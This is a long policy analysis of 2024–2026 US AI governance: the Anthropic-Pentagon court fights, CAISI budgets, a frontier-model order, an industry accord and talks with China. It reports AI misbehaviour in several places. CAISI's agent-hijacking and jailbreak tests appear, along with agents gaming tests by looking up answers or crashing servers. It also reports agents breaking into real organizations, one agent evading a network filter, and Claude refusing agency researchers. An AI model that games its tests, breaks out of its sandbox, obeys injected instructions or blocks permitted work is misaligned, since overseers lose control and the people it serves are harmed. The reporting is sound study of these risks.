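The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage its systems. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

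Lin's strongest evidence was how the Pentagon's case had changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim and warned instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin thought this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism.

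The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, made under a 2018 law, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm, and that Anthropic was one because the way it trained Claude might constrain the military.

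Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind this worry. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin's account makes this evidence look weaker. She described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and said that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation.

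The two courts were interpreting different laws, and both may have read them correctly, but they disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court thought he was reacting to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

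Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts under the 2018 law. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably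 take the case. On CNBC that day, Michael again called Anthropic a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether it was using Claude for anything else.

### What the June 2026 memorandum requires

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, three days after his executive order on frontier models. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

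Agencies had 120 days, until early October, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Trump wanted to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to security agencies. He also complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", probably a reference to Claude. Agencies may customize commercial models that don't suit a mission, or build their own.

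Trump's advisers had 90 days to plan how security agencies would get enough computing power. The plan was to include new high-security facilities for running future AI systems and a range where agencies could test AI for national security work. Both depend on money from Congress.

The AI that agencies use must be reliable, controllable, robust and steerable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is close to what AI safety researchers mean by alignment. The NSA and the intelligence director had 120 days to propose standard tests. Companies must not be able to disable a system the military depends on, or to make significant changes to it without the government's approval. Agencies can enforce this rule through contracts.

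Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their people use AI, and agencies may not use it for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. This ban doesn't settle the argument with Anthropic, which was worried about lawful surveillance. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons but did not prohibit such weapons.

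The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but one clause fits the company well. It requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that agencies can do so "for default or for convenience", meaning either because the company broke the contract or without any fault on its part. The clause also covers subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by selling through Palantir.

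Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats. These exceptions could matter for Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using it, weeks after Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic's products.

### Adoption rules and assurance rules

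The adoption rules are racing measures, but most of the assurance rules are harder to classify:

| Provision of the June 2026 memorandum | Classification | Does it limit what companies may build? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster purchases from several suppliers | Racing | No |
| High-security computing facilities | Mainly racing; the security also guards against theft | No |
| Standard tests, and research on reliability and control | Caution in the government's own use | No |
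| No company can disable or secretly change a system | Government control over suppliers | No, only what it may sell to security agencies |
| Ending contracts with companies that act against policy | Depends on which policy the company violates | No |

The testing rules could reduce loss of control, because a good test might reveal that a model ignores orders or hides what it is doing. But they cover only AI that security agencies use, so a company can still sell a failed model to anyone else. The rules' value also depends on whether agencies wait for the test results. The memorandum directs agencies to provide frontier models "without delay", and Hegseth's earlier strategy called for accepting some risk for speed.

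The rule against disabling systems protects commanders from a supplier that changes its mind during a war, which is a reasonable protection to want. It would not protect them from a model that misbehaves on its own, and it could remove a safeguard if the company noticed a fault before the military did. The rule may change little for Claude, since Anthropic already had no way to disable a deployed model.

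In the Anthropic dispute, the government used AI's unpredictability as a reason to exclude the more cautious company. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

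But every frontier model is unpredictable, including those the Pentagon kept buying from other companies. If unpredictability were the main concern, the Pentagon would have restricted all of them, or at least kept them out of autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted. Thayer (2026) made a better argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a company may decline the military's business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for operations. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth tried to do.

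### Near-term AGI, military usefulness and revenue

Ordinary military usefulness explains most of the contracts. Models that summarize intelligence, write software or find security flaws would be worth buying even if AI stopped improving. Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" because it could find and fix software flaws, not because he thought it was close to AGI. In the public text of his memorandum, Trump calls AI one of the most transformative technologies in the history of national security but never mentions AGI.

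The size of the contracts also suggests that officials were experimenting. If the Pentagon had expected AGI within two years and thought it would decide wars, $200 million contracts would have been a very small commitment. Officials might have answered that private investors were already paying for the research, so the government only needed access to the results.

Belief in near-term AGI may have mattered more in 2024, when Buchanan was in the White House and wanted the military ready for new models. Someone who expects fast progress also has more reason to change buying procedures than to buy one particular product. But the Pentagon has often bought software so slowly that it was out of date on arrival, so officials could have wanted faster procedures without expecting AGI.

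The Anthropic dispute is some evidence against the view that officials were racing to AGI. Someone who wanted the military to have the most powerful AI as early as possible should have hesitated to exclude one of the few companies able to build it, especially over two uses. Hegseth may have thought the other suppliers were good enough. Or he may have believed that very powerful AI was coming, so the government had to settle early who would control it. That would be a kind of belief in near-term AGI, but his public statements were about soldiers' lives and "Silicon Valley ideology", and a wish to control suppliers is enough to explain them.

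Contract revenue doesn't explain much of why the companies signed. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have added only about 2%. But a defense contract can bring other business. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly because military contractors and other customers might leave. A company that works with the Pentagon may also hope the government will listen to it when writing AI rules or deciding who gets electricity and land.

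Money therefore helps explain why companies dropped their limits, but not why Anthropic kept two of them at such a cost. Amodei had argued since 2024 that democracies should use powerful AI to stay militarily ahead of their rivals, and Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. He evidently wanted the United States to stay ahead but did not trust its government with every lawful use of AI.

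## What the government spends on loss of control and on acceleration

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. The federal office that tests AI models for dangers had about $10 million that year, a twentieth of one contract's maximum. Gaps like this are the simplest evidence that the government raced and did little about loss of control, although testing AI also costs less than building weapons.

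### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in fiscal year 2024.

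In April 2024 Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. He was a former OpenAI researcher who had worked for years on keeping advanced AI under human control, so at least one of the institute's leaders took loss of control seriously.

The institute depended on companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. It published two reports on such tests that year, both with its British counterpart. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second covered OpenAI's o1.

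The testers checked how much the models could help with biology, hacking, and developing software and AI. On 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. It did about as well as earlier models on the AI development tasks. Those tasks are relevant to loss of control because people may struggle to supervise AI that builds better AI. But neither report covered whether a model would deceive its operators or resist correction.

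In November 2024 the institute set up a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to pool the government's expertise. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed the task force's members as the Pentagon, the NSA, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The task force runs tests that require specialist knowledge of subjects such as nuclear weapons, and passes its findings to national security agencies.

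### Vance's Paris speech and the new name

Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He added that not all safety concerns would be dropped. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The institute's director had resigned a few days before the speech.

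Vance's speech clearly opposed caution, but it is poor evidence that belief in AGI caused racing. He said that AI would never replace human beings, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI soon, though he may only have wanted to reassure workers. His stated reasons for going faster were mostly economic, including a suspicion that large companies wanted safety rules to keep out smaller competitors.

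On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. But the institute's standards were voluntary, so they had limited only those who chose to follow them.

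The renamed office kept much of its earlier work. The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI. It was to make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as the institute had done. It was also to evaluate rivals' models and make sure that the United States dominated international AI standards, but the list did not include loss of control.

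### What CAISI has tested

By March 2026 CAISI had similar agreements with three frontier labs. The companies waived their terms of service so that CAISI staff could try to bypass the models' safeguards.

Much of CAISI's published work has been about China. In September 2025 it compared several DeepSeek models with American ones and found the Chinese models less capable and less secure. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

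CAISI also studies the security of AI agents, including hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. The institute published its first experiments on hijacking in January 2025, before it was renamed. New attacks it designed with its British counterpart hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of attempts, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

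CAISI later automated this search with a program that keeps the most successful attacks and varies them to find better ones. NIST concluded that standard security tests often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt. A hijacked agent acts against its user's wishes but serves another person, so hijacking is closer to misuse than to loss of control.

The closest thing to a published result on loss of control is CAISI's research on agents that cheat in tests. Some agents looked up the answers to hacking exercises online, and some crashed a server instead of finding the flaw they were supposed to exploit. They were pursuing a high score in ways the testers had not intended. This is a small example of the problem because people could read the records afterwards and fix the tests, but an agent doing more important work could do more harm in the same way.

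CAISI may have learned more in private, because it shares some results only with companies and other agencies. Still, none of the five focus areas that NIST gave for CAISI in March 2026 mentioned loss of control. They were:

- spreading the use of AI in the American economy
- getting other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

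### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 actions in three parts: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. More than 25 of the actions name NIST.

The White House's page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists 15 headings under innovation. Nine are about developing or using AI faster, for example by removing regulations, publishing model weights, building scientific datasets and getting AI into the Pentagon. Two, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", are about understanding and testing AI. The other four cover free speech, workers, theft of AI technology and faked evidence in court.

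The infrastructure part mainly covers permits, electricity and chip factories, though it also includes cybersecurity and plans for responding to AI failures. In the diplomacy and security part, the White House gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks. It also asked for export controls on more chipmaking equipment and for stricter checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

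Counting headings gives only a rough measure of the White House's priorities, because it weights large and small programs equally. But the two headings on understanding and testing are more than token mentions. In the plan's passage on interpretability (finding out how a model produces its answers), the White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", as quoted in Insurance Journal (2025). It proposed a DARPA research program on interpretability and control, and wanted these subjects included in the government's next strategic plan for AI research. A researcher at IAPS welcomed both proposals.

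The White House justified this research on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Sullivan had made nearly the same argument for Biden's memorandum in 2024. Research done to make AI usable in weapons may also help people control AGI, but officials could want it without thinking about AGI. An Insurance Journal article criticized the plan for not considering how AGI or superintelligence would make the problem worse.

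AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from a conservative think tank, listed interpretability among the gaps that the plan "overlooks". That is too harsh, since the plan has a section on it, but the section came without a budget. In January 2026 the House Science Committee described what had followed from the plan. It mentioned these sums from the National Science Foundation (NSF):

- up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can run remotely with AI
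- $75 million for open AI models for science, to which Nvidia would add $77 million

It gave no sum for research on interpretability or control. Testing got money through CAISI, but no more than CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had received under Biden.

In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan argued that the White House was relying on the National Science Foundation for research on trustworthy and interpretable AI while "gutting" the agency. Trump had asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half. Congress refused and gave it about $8.75 billion for 2026, slightly less than the year before, so the foundation could still fund such research.

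### Federal money from 2024 to 2027

The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal year 2026 ended in September 2026. The table marks which figures are presidential requests, because Congress often provides quite a different amount. It leaves out private investment, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | Up to $10 million | $10 million | Up to $10 million | $27 million (request) |
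| All NIST work on AI, including CAISI | — | $51 million | $56 million | $73 million (request) |
| Energy Department AI programs | — | $455 million (request) | $150 million | — |
| Pentagon AI | $1.8 billion (request) | $1.8 billion (request) | — | — |
| Pentagon autonomy and drones | — | — | $13.4 billion (request) | $53.6 billion (request) |

Agencies do not report spending on AI safety and control research separately. The NIST row is the closest substitute, but much of that money goes to other work, such as technical standards and tools for detecting faked images. The NSF ran a $20 million program on safe AI in 2023 and 2024, partly with money from Open Philanthropy.

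For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, the testing office. These figures come from Congress's explanation of its spending law, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on a vendor's blog, gives the same $10 million figure for 2024 and 2025.

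The Energy Department's two figures cover different things. Biden's request was for AI across the department, including some work on safety, while the $150 million in Trump's 2025 tax and spending law was for AI models built on the department's scientific data. In July 2026 the White House also pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, although it expected total federal spending on science to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The table leaves out this pledge because it is not an appropriation.

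For every dollar that CAISI or its predecessor received or would receive, there was:

- $180 in the Pentagon's request for AI in 2025
- about $45 in the Energy Department's request for AI in 2025, and $15 in the money Congress gave it for AI models in 2026
- about $2,000 in the Pentagon's request for autonomy and drones in 2027, measured against the request for CAISI

The last ratio is the most striking but the least reliable. The $53.6 billion covers autonomy, drones and delivering supplies in dangerous places, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described a slightly higher sum, $54.6 billion, as the budget of a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That office received $225.9 million the year before.

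Part of that increase is existing spending moved into the group's budget. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the group took over Replicator, a program begun under Biden to buy thousands of cheap drones. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts" for the first time, including buying drones, training troops and maintenance. Congress may also refuse much of the increase. The Pentagon's total request of $1.5 trillion relied on $350 billion from a separate bill outside the yearly spending process.

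CAISI fared better than the rest of NIST in the 2027 budget request. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposed an increase only for its AI program, and all of the extra $16 million would go to CAISI. The White House wanted to cut NIST as a whole by $993 million, or 54%, though about two-thirds of the cut was money for projects that members of Congress had added. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the request for CAISI at $28 million, apparently because it counted an inflation adjustment as part of the increase.

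NIST gave mainly competitive reasons for the increase. It wanted to speed up innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It planned to spend $11 million on rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The tests would look for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and CAISI would also assess how fast AI was progressing around the world. That last assessment would be useful both to people worried about AGI and to people who only wanted to know how far behind China was.

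The response test gives little evidence that belief in AGI produced caution here. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and more officials took AGI seriously, but the testing office's budget stayed at $10 million. The 2027 request would nearly triple it, so officials may have become more worried, although they described the increase as a way to win.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Comparing spending on CAISI with spending on drones is unfair to the government, because hardware costs far more than tests. A small team can test a finished model without paying to train it, so even a government very afraid of AGI would probably spend less on testing models than on buying drones. NIST planned to use the 2027 increase to add 34 positions, including AI scientists and two offensive hacking specialists, and expected to publish eight test reports a year instead of four.

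The gap is still large in fairer comparisons with other spending on software and research. The NSF's $75 million for open scientific models is more than seven times CAISI's 2026 budget. Britain spends about eight times as much on its equivalent of CAISI as the US spends on CAISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), although most of the leading frontier labs are American.

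Some defense money also pays for reliability testing, because the Pentagon has to check whether an autonomous drone follows orders and hits the right target. If it spent 1% of its $53.6 billion request on such tests, that would be $536 million, about 20 times the request for CAISI. The ratios therefore understate what the government spends on making its own AI reliable. But tests of a drone's software are unlikely to reveal whether the next frontier model will deceive its makers, and the Pentagon has no duty to test models it doesn't use.

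A better objection is that regulation costs the government little. Biden's requirement that companies report training runs cost taxpayers almost nothing, and Congress could require companies to pay for outside testing before releasing a model. A government could therefore be very cautious on a small budget, so a low budget suggests a lack of caution only if the government's legal powers are also weak.

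CAISI can't require a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and the voluntary testing framework that Trump set up in 2026 did not change that. No law establishes the office, so a commerce secretary can rename or reorganize it, as Lutnick did. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

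Enforcing rules also costs more than writing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip controls, is in the same department as CAISI and also spends most of its money on staff. Its 2026 budget was $235 million, more than 23 times CAISI's. Even so, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points to reports that underfunding at the bureau has contributed to chip smuggling. MeriTalk reported that the White House requested another $215 million for the bureau in 2027, partly to hire agents to investigate the theft of American technology. Officials were therefore willing to pay for people to enforce limits on China's AI.

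CAISI's staff is small too. NIST had 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026, and only some of them were at CAISI. The most senior scientists it planned to hire in 2027 would earn about $169,000 a year, much less than frontier labs pay, so a larger budget alone might not attract the people it needs.

The office also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In the autumn the government renamed the office again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to stop using the term artificial intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed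 poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

ABC News reported that some critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the office more influence and money. By then the office had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. A few months earlier, NIST had asked Congress for money to publish eight reports a year.

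## The 2026 frontier-model order, the White House accord and talks with China

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. During testing by their developers that summer, AI agents broke into real organizations' computers. Until then the Trump administration had mostly treated caution about AI as an obstacle to winning. Between June and November it arranged for the government to examine new models early, signed an accord with six technology companies and opened talks with China about AI risks, but none of these measures requires American AI companies to do anything.

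### The order Trump first refused to sign

In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models, then abruptly canceled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China.

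That objection doesn't depend on AGI, because anything that delays American companies could shrink their lead. Musk and Zuckerberg also ran companies whose models the government might have wanted to examine.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. One change cut the government's time to examine a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing, so companies could decline the "blocker" review. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but the May draft had dropped that stricter idea before the overnight campaign began.

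### How the reviews work

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed order, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up the system. It has several steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
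3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in these provisions authorizes a mandatory license or approval for developing or releasing a model.

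The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, which might come later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could take part by offering the government a model just one day before its partners get it.

The label depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count. The tests may still identify some models with a high risk of loss of control, since a model that hacks well has a better chance of escaping from its operators' computers, but they measure whether a model could do this, not whether it would try. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, an article on the German technology site heise online, describes a "gaping hole" in the order on the security of AI itself.

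Much of the order is about defending computers from hackers who use AI. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can find software flaws and coordinate patches. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

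The reviews are a cautious policy, but they slow only the developers who agree to them. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, was right that they were a large change for this administration, whose vice president had complained in Paris about "hand-wringing" over safety. They were only partly an improvement on Biden's policies. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on large training runs, while Trump's lets them decide whether to talk to the government at all. But officials learn more from testing a model than from reading its developer's report.

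Biden had put the AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary tests before release. Under Trump's order, the NSA director makes the decisions and NIST, the institute's parent agency, has only a consultative role, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review (2026). The NSA knows far more about hacking than NIST, but it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Early access to a model that is very good at hacking could help it do both.

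Critics disagreed about whether the reviews were really voluntary. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Thierer worried that officials could use such an open-ended order to control other aspects of AI, including content. His suspicion has some basis, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier for refusing a contract term. A company that sells to the government might therefore hesitate to refuse a review. But that pressure works only on companies that need the government's goodwill, and the order has no penalty for others that refuse.

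### AI agents break into real systems

In July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, about 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. On 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters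 reported.

The June order was designed to prepare for people who use AI to attack computers, whereas these incidents were a form of loss of control. Its reviews also come too late, because the government gets access shortly before a model's release, and these agents caused trouble while the companies were still training and testing them. If the government's own security was poor, a classified hacking test might even have given an agent another reason to misbehave.

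The companies' pauses did more to slow frontier AI than any federal measure in this period. But a lab that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which is a weakness of relying on companies. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules and pointed to their own pauses (Grande 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). They may have been worried about safety, about being the only ones to stop, or both.

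### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that these include internal controls, a board committee at each company and an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

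The arrangement resembles financial auditing at public companies. Managers maintain internal controls, a board committee oversees them, and outside accountants examine the accounts. That system works because the law requires it, accountants agree on what correct accounts look like, and a regulator can punish companies that lie. No comparable agreement exists on what a safe frontier model looks like, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures without learning whether its next model will follow instructions.

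The accord is a cautious policy that binds no one. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, groups it with the administration's other voluntary, industry-led safeguards and contrasts them with state law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The accord could still add protection if the auditors examine more than the state does, or if a board stops a release that managers wanted. The summer's incidents happened at companies that already had safety teams and published safety policies, although the accord's supporters can argue that companies know their own models better than any official does.

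### A new name for AI and a task force

Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The change covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents but not the wording of laws, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, Trump reasoned that the latest systems had outgrown the older meaning of artificial intelligence. He also told officials to propose a federal definition of super intelligence.

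The order makes officials' beliefs harder to study, though it neither speeds up AI nor restrains it. When officials wrote about superintelligence before the order, they were probably making a claim about the future. They may now use the word for an existing tool, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

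The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that, under its charter, the force must also review how the government learns about AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents. The force is to suggest how agencies could respond better with their existing powers.

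Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes more of his statement, in which he added that not being first increases the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help the country address them. This is close to the lead-as-buffer argument. It fits Chinese cyberattacks fairly well, since the country with the best AI can probably defend itself better, but it fits the summer's break-ins badly, because American companies that were already ahead built the agents involved.

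Clayton also did not say that the country would use any of its lead to slow down. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the force would leave most management of AI's risks to the industry, according to *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*, an article on the Greek news site To Thema Online. The force's stated purpose therefore makes it mainly a racing policy, though its review of incidents is a cautious element. Its recommendations could change that judgment.

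### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, before Trump's second term. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026 during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

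Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said that both leaders had accepted Trump's new term (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026), but Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune).

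Trump did not sound committed to the talks with China at first. On 29 September, the day of the accord, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, Cybernews reported. But Bessent kept the dialogue going. In a speech in November, he said the two governments would warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same aims and adds that Bessent wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

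The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less precise, since even a commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

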